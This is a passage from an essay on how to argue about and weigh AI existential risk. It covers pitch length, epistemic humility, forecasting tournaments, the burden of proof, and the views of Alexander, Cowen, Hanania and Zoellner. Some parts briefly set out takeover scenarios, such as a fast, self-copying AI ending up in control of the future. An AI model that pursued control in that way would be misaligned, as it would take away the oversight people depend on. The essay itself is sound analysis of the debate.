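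The essay also objects to wording that no ordinary person would use. In its argument about a second species, AI Impacts writes that an orangutan uses a stick to "control juice" while humans control the orangutan, and asks whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The essay suggests asking instead whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists. One reader preferred the original question because it was more direct. Another thought it silly, since orangutans didn't invent humans. The essay's author admits to not testing any of this rigorously. Showing each version to a few hundred people would give better evidence than the discussion did.

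Another way to shorten the pitch is to drop part of the argument. An effective altruist who works on AI safety has advised the movement to stop introducing existential risk with moral philosophy about future generations. He thinks it should be enough to say that there is a 1% chance of extinction in his lifetime from a problem that fewer than 500 people are working on. In his view, listeners will tolerate only so many strange ideas, so a speaker should concentrate on convincing them that the risk is real.

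Several people replied that this leaves out too much. One pointed out that a listener also needs to believe somebody has a good plan for reducing the 1%, but people in the field disagree about whether most safety research helps. Someone who already campaigns against factory farming can answer that their own problem is important and neglected too. To win that person over, the speaker needs a detailed case, possibly including the philosophy.

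Another critic noted that the adviser's own case for taking AI seriously ran to more than a page, while the philosophical argument that future people matter can be made in a few sentences. Introductory courses also attract people who enjoy ethical arguments, so a pitch designed for the general public may be wrong for them.

One reply used arithmetic. Suppose that $100 billion would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and count only the next seven generations, with 8 billion people in each:

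$100 billion / (7 × 8 billion × 0.001) ≈ $1,800 per life

Preventing malaria saves a life for about $4,500. Because the first figure is so uncertain, the critic thought it didn't clearly justify changing careers. Someone else estimated that the same reduction would cost less than $10 billion, or under $180 per life. So the short pitch may be enough, but only if the lower estimate is right, and a listener needs the longer version to check that. The adviser eventually agreed to keep some of the philosophy in introductory courses, as long as it came after the case for the risk.

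A bad short version might also make the whole subject look foolish. Field suggests that experts may be sceptical partly because the public debate presents "cartoonish" versions of the worry, as in the *Terminator* films. In his survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and people who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. That fits his suggestion, but the cause could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. In a small example from Cantor's essay, a simplification backfired. The essay said readers were probably thinking that a clever AI would realise its goal was stupid. One participant had not been thinking that, felt patronised and stopped reading.

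### Changing the length and nothing else

None of these experiments changed an argument's length while keeping its content the same. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the length similar and changed the subject. Alexander's essays and Gates's texts differed in length, content, style and author.

An experiment comparing short and long arguments is hard to design because a longer version with more evidence also has different content, while one that only repeats itself tests padding, which nobody recommends. Researchers could separate these effects by giving each participant one of four texts: a bare list of premises, such as the eight in the full argument from misalignment; the same premises stated in many more words; the same premises with evidence and examples, at the same length as the second text; or an equally long text about something else. A month later, the researchers could ask participants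 how likely the conclusion is and have them explain the argument, since someone may be persuaded without having understood it.

If ratings varied as much as before, they would need nearly 1,600 readers for each text, or more than 6,000 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference between two texts.

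## Whether epistemic humility favours brief or detailed reasoning

Epistemic humility means allowing for the limits of your own knowledge and reasoning when you form beliefs, including when you decide how far a persuasive argument should change your mind. People on both sides of the dispute about AI appeal to it. Some say that a humble person distrusts long arguments because it is easy to go wrong in them. Others think it is arrogant to ignore a danger just because it takes a long time to explain.

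### The argument for distrusting long reasoning

With its premises written out, the argument for distrust is:

1. Most people can't reliably find the mistake in a long or clever argument.
2. So a false argument will often convince them as easily as a true one.
3. An argument that would be equally convincing whether or not its conclusion was true is no evidence for that conclusion.
4. People without evidence of their own should believe what most experts believe.

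So someone who hears a long argument for AI doom should go on believing what most experts believe.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander, who ran the experiment with five essays, gives a good example of the first two premises. He used to read Immanuel Velikovsky, who held that Venus had been a comet and that historians were badly wrong about the ancient Near East. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks ended this cycle. Several were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, but they couldn't all be right, since Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would believe the archaeology professors. He says that if someone now gives him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was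 completely different from the standard account, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

The third premise follows from the formula for odds, with "this argument convinced me" as the evidence. Suppose you start out 5% confident that the danger is real. If it were real, there would be a 90% chance that someone produced an argument that convinced you. If it were imaginary, there would still be an 80% chance, because clever people can make a convincing case for an imaginary danger. Being convinced should therefore raise your confidence only from 5% to 5.6%. If you were better at spotting mistakes, and the 80% fell to 30%, being convinced should raise it to 13.6%. How much you should learn from an argument therefore depends on how good you are at rejecting bad ones.

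In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies a similar test to whole styles of argument. He asks how hard it would be to abuse a style to defend something you had already decided for other reasons. If it could defend anything, its conclusions are worthless. He recommends holding firm moral principles that override slick reasoning, and avoiding incentives that would distort your judgement.

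Buterin also advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up the most advanced autonomous AI. It would be easy to talk yourself into such a job by reasoning that someone will build the technology anyway, that a careful company is better than a careless one, and that the company needs worried people on the inside. Each step is plausible, but it would seem just as plausible to someone who mainly wanted the salary. So distrust of clever reasoning can also count against building AI.

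Short arguments can be just as misleading. In "Pascal's Mugging", an argument that takes one sentence, a stranger promises you a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to be worth your wallet. Alexander has never heard a coherent refutation of this argument or met anyone who lives by it.

A different problem with the fourth premise is that experts can persuade one another of bad ideas. A law student who had researched the history of eugenics commented under Alexander's essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. The US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, and the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Someone who deferred to the best legal and scientific opinion of the time could easily have been wrong about it.

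Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies his rule only to fields that he knows little about and that are full of deceptive arguments. He thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but are also the only people who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false.

### The argument for hearing people out

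The opposing argument from humility is:

1. A danger can be real even if nobody can explain it briefly.
2. Someone who ignores every long argument will treat such a danger as if it were imaginary.
3. That is reasonable only for someone who is nearly certain that no such danger exists.
4. Nobody knows enough about a completely new technology to be nearly certain of that.

So it is overconfident to ignore every long argument about AI.

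*X-Risk Agnosticism* supports the fourth premise by showing how uncertain the starting point is. Its author notes that human history suggests optimism, since we have never wiped ourselves out, but that we see no alien civilisations, which might mean that something usually stops them from surviving or spreading. The author thinks society should invest something in reducing the risk of a global catastrophe unless we can put the probability below perhaps one in a million. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets a higher threshold, recommending urgent investigation and precautions if there is a 1% chance that, within a decade, we will develop technology that we can't be confident of surviving.

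The third premise is the weak one. Alexander isn't certain that the historians are right, but he ignores arguments about the Bronze Age because he thinks listening wouldn't help him find out. If he is as gullible as he thinks, he loses nothing by ignoring them. Nobody has time to listen to every crank, either. One of Zoellner's readers worried that people who take AI doom seriously without strong arguments would end up obsessing over countless other dangers. Another answered that AI stands out because many people he considers smart think it is dangerous.

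That answer supports the second argument by appealing to the respect for experts in the first. Archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, whereas Hinton and Russell are among the scientists who fear AI. An outsider who defers to experts has good reason to think a long argument for AI doom is worth hearing, but doesn't have to accept it.

### Zoellner's update and the choice of prior

Zoellner distrusts long arguments and defers to forecasters. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, he starts from a prediction market's 13% and counts the "weak" arguments as one bit of evidence. That doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 23%, not the 30% he gives. He presents even this update as generous, since it assumes that nobody in the market had ever heard that AGI might be dangerous. Many of them surely had, so he has reason to stay closer to 13%.

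His answer depends much more on where he starts. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report a median of 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. This is what one bit of evidence does to several possible priors:

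| Starting point | Before | After doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster in 2022 | 0.38% | 0.76% |
| Median AI expert in 2022 | 3% | 5.8% |
| Zoellner's prediction market in 2024 | 13% | 23% |
| Alexander in 2023 | 33% | 50% |
| Someone who starts at even odds | 50% | 67% |

Getting from 0.38% to 13% takes more than five doublings, so Zoellner's choice between deferring to the superforecasters and deferring to the market affects his estimate far more than whether he counts the weak arguments at all. He asks people who disagree with him not to challenge his base rate, even though his estimate depends mostly on it.

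### Deferring to experts who disagree

Individual forecasts varied even more than the medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, a quarter gave 1% or more, and a quarter gave figures too close to zero for Narayanan and Kapoor to read off the graph. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor add that rerunning the tournament or wording the questions differently might produce different numbers.

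Estimates depend on the wording of the question. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100. Zoellner's reader who started from about 50% set no deadline and counted permanent dystopias as doom, but his estimate for the first decade after AGI was close to Zoellner's own 2–20%. Even a careful writer can mix up two questions. Alexander describes his 33% as the chance of "existential risk" in one part of his essay and of human extinction in another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) recommends using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, because most of the debate is about that. Estimates using this definition should be lower than ones that also count a permanent loss of power.

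Suppose someone overcomes all this and finds five equally qualified experts who answer the same question with 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 40%. The median, 3%, better describes typical expert opinion, but someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the correct estimate should use the average, which is nearly 11%. Most of that average comes from the most worried expert, without whom it would be 3.4%. An outsider has to look at that expert's reasons to decide whether the expert belongs on the list.

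Zoellner's readers objected that a prediction market isn't a group of experts, and that the middle of a wide range of opinions isn't a consensus. A further problem is that people who bet on human extinction can't collect their winnings if they are right, so they have little reason to push the market price up to what they believe.

Deference can also become circular. If everyone reports what they think everyone else thinks, a thousand answers may contain no more information than the first few. When one reader cited the opinions of smart people as a reason to worry, another replied that the discussion would be better left to those with "an actual independently informed opinion".

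Deferring to experts still rules out near-certainty either way. A layperson who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone, or sure that it can't, disagrees with nearly all the experts in the tournament. But deference leaves a humble person with such a wide range of plausible estimates that the arguments still matter.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that humility requires giving up on such forecasts. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a radical new technology. When the printing press appeared, nobody knew that it would help bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen would still choose to have the printing press, and he expects AI to do considerably more good than harm. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about existential risk,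 which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely.

He also distrusts how people become worried. Destroying is easier than creating, and describing the end of everything is easier than describing how a new world would fit together. So he thinks that the longer people argue about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they will become. He is especially wary of any "nine-part argument" that relies on eight novel concepts from LessWrong discussions that were by then eleven years old.

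Cowen anticipates the reply that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Most Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety and slow technological change, and he thinks this period will end whatever they do about AI, so they should at least get the benefits of AI. He sees no prospect of an international agreement to slow down, and he would rather have America ahead than China. But he supports work on alignment and has helped to fund some.

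In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog), Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander tries three other versions of the argument, looking for a stronger one.

One argument is that hardly anything kills humanity, so we should assume AI won't either. Alexander replies that we have no experience of building something cleverer than ourselves. Somebody could point to a hundred major inventions that didn't wipe us out, and somebody else could point to about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one. Each would need to argue why their own comparison is the better one.

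Extinction isn't necessarily unlikely just because it is one of many possible outcomes. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might have died long ago. If he lists a hundred possibilities and only one is that the aliens kill everyone, it doesn't follow that the chance of that is 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely.

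The last is that we should treat a danger as nonexistent until someone proves it is real. Alexander compares this to the early days of Covid, when doctors reassured people that there was no evidence of the virus spreading from person to person, although nobody had done the studies yet.

Alexander's starship example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that not knowing is the same as being safe. His rule for total uncertainty is less helpful. He gives a 50% probability to any statement he knows nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", but the aliens on the starship can't have a 50% chance each of killing us, being peaceful scientists and being dead, because those chances add up to 150%.

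Another blogger replies differently to Cowen, arguing that the danger doesn't depend on a specific scenario. In his view, if people create something that is more intelligent and much faster than they are and can copy itself, and somebody gives it a goal, it will by default end up in control of the future. He thinks most futures that humans don't control would be terrible by human standards, however they come about. When fire was discovered, someone could have predicted that humans would come to dominate other animals, even though nobody could have predicted steam engines.

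This avoids the need for the nine-part argument, since a person can reject many of the details and still worry. But "most futures" raises the same difficulty as counting an AI's possible goals. The premises of the blogger's shorter argument still need support.

Alexander's essay on learned helplessness suggests a better defence of Cowen than any of the three that Alexander tries. Cowen claims that arguing about the future makes people pessimistic whether or not the future is bad. If so, someone who has argued themselves into pessimism has learned nothing about AI, just as Alexander learned nothing about Venus from being convinced by Velikovsky. Cowen then has to choose between going ahead and holding back without being able to predict the outcome of either. He chooses to go ahead because he can already see the benefits, not because he infers from his uncertainty that AI is safe.

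The tournament provides some evidence against the claim about pessimism, because the participants argued for months and mostly kept their original views. Cowen would also need to state the prior he wants people to keep, since, as Alexander complains, "distant possibility" could mean 33% or 1%. And Cowen isn't consistently agnostic. He predicts that the good will outweigh the bad, that AI may prolong American dominance and that nations won't cooperate. If nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of AI, he can't foresee the first two. Finally, even if people will have to develop AI sooner or later, they can still choose to spend longer checking that it's safe.

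### The burden of proof

Cowen continued the argument two months later in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), saying that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. Hanania would ask more of them than of their opponents because he thinks the burden of proof is on whichever side has an elaborate story to tell. He would treat stories about intelligent machines like most science fiction, which we can dismiss as a forecast without saying exactly where each book goes wrong.

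Hanania compares the case for AI doom with the belief that aliens have visited Earth. That belief requires aliens to exist, to want to visit, to be able to get here and to think the trip worth the effort. It also requires them to be clever enough to travel between stars but careless enough to keep appearing in grainy photographs. But alien visits that had already happened should have left better evidence by now, whereas a catastrophe that nobody expects until AI is much more powerful would not have left any.

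One of Hanania's readers remarked that the future will resemble science fiction either way, and that people are only arguing about the subgenre. Hanania expects AI to be "a massive boon for humanity" if it doesn't destroy us. A world in which machines outdo everyone at everything while people stay safely in charge of them is quite an elaborate story too. One of Zoellner's readers similarly told him that the case for survival is just as incomplete, and that he, too, owed people a good argument.

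Sceptics have done less to spell out their arguments. Swoboda and colleagues found that academics had hardly ever developed the popular objections rigorously, and set out three of them as premises and conclusions. The best known is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for this and thought it more likely that ChatGPT had attracted the investment and made people worry. Even if this objection were sound, it would only show where people should direct their attention, and the existential risk could still be real.

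"Burden of proof" is confusing here because the phrase comes from the courts, where it determines what to do when people are unsure. A juror who thinks there is an 80% chance that Jones murdered Smith should vote to acquit Jones, even while believing he probably did it. We choose that rule because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Many countries choose the opposite rule for new medicines, and a company has to show that its product is safe enough before selling it.

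Neither side has a burden of proof on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe have to add up to 100%, so anyone who lowers one raises the other. For decisions about what to do, the burden can fall on different people. A company that wants to build a superintelligence should have to show that it can control it, and a government that wants to ban one should have to show that the ban is worth what people would lose. Hanania has a good reason for the second requirement. He fears that frightened politicians could delay a much better future indefinitely, and thinks something like this happened with nuclear power.

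### Whether governments should use such probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They describe three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to generalise from similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction caused by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can do something like this for asteroids, since they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts varies with their energy, but nobody has such a theory about AI. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

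Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary events is almost no evidence of how well they forecast rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell from a standard scoring rule which forecaster was better. So a forecaster with an excellent record on elections and wars could be overstating every one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold without their record showing it.

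They also object on political grounds, because they believe a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops a company from releasing a model, it should be able to explain why, and it can't do that by citing a number with no reasons behind it. This is a strong argument for publishing the reasons, and it supports Chalmers's original request.

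In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the probability estimates. People who refuse to give probabilities use words such as "negligible" instead, and readers interpret those words in very different ways. She also argues that the estimates can be useful even if repeating the tournament might change them. On Metaculus, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers learned something from the rise while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. The example gives her argument only limited support, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where forecasters soon find out whether they were right.

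Another of her examples is more useful, partly because it contains a mistake. Suppose you put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. Then AI helps someone shut down the American power grid for a day. You had given that only a 1% chance, and you raise your estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. She had expected it, so she moves only to 10.2%. But your numbers are inconsistent. If there was a 1% chance of the attack, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it, the chance of catastrophe was already at least one in 100,000, which is ten times your original estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if you had said only that you thought a catastrophe very unlikely and would worry more after an attack.

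Refusing to use probabilities doesn't free governments from judging risks. Hickman says Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would itself increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. They also favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates, and she asks which range. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to a related idea in Narayanan and Kapoor's later work, that governments can put "speculative" risks in a separate category and give them lower priority. Somebody has to decide which risks go in that category, and it is hard to see how they could without some idea of how likely each one is.

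The exact probability hardly matters for cheap measures. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is 3,800 times the one-in-a-million threshold in *X-Risk Agnosticism*, so people with estimates anywhere from 0.38% to 12% could agree to pay for research. The case for banning superintelligence is much more finely balanced, and estimates of 0.38% and 12% could lead to opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is therefore most important for expensive policies such as a ban.

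### What to do with a long argument

A humble reader can examine the premises of a long argument instead of accepting or ignoring the whole thing, and it usually makes sense to begin with the weakest premise. Suppose an argument has eight premises, and you give seven of them a 90% chance of being true and the last one 20%, in each case assuming that the earlier premises are true. The chance that all eight are true is about 10%. If you study the weak premise and decide that it deserves 40%, that chance doubles. If you spend the same time raising one of the others from 90% to 95%, it hardly changes.

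People who disagree about the conclusion can sometimes agree on where the weak premise is. One of Zoellner's readers thought the arguments for doom dealt at length with how an AI could kill everyone, but too little with why it would want to. Another replied that some disasters don't require the AI to want anything: a person could use AI to design a virus, an AI running the whole planet could make a catastrophic error, or a race to build AI could lead to a world war. Someone who doubts the premise about motives can therefore set it aside and see how much of the risk remains.

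Readers can also test their own ability to judge such arguments, as Alexander did by accident. Someone who finds the case for doom convincing can read the best case against it, then a few confident arguments for other disasters in the same style. If all of them seem equally convincing, the reader has reason to give little weight to being convinced. Their judgement deserves more weight if they can find specific mistakes in some of the arguments but not in others.

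It also helps to look for predictions that an argument has already made. Companies now sell AIs that pursue goals on their own, as the argument from misalignment requires, but this should raise a reader's confidence in the argument only to the extent that its opponents expected otherwise. In his essay, Hanania estimated a 35% chance that AI research would stagnate indefinitely, so rapid progress since then counts against that objection, but not against Cowen, who expected AI to transform the world.

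Zoellner has made predictions that readers can use in the same way. In October 2024 he expected AGI in roughly 3 to 15 years. He thought most of the danger came from AGI arriving early, and put the probability of doom below 1% if it arrived after 2040. So he should become less worried with each year that passes without AGI, and more worried if it arrives soon.
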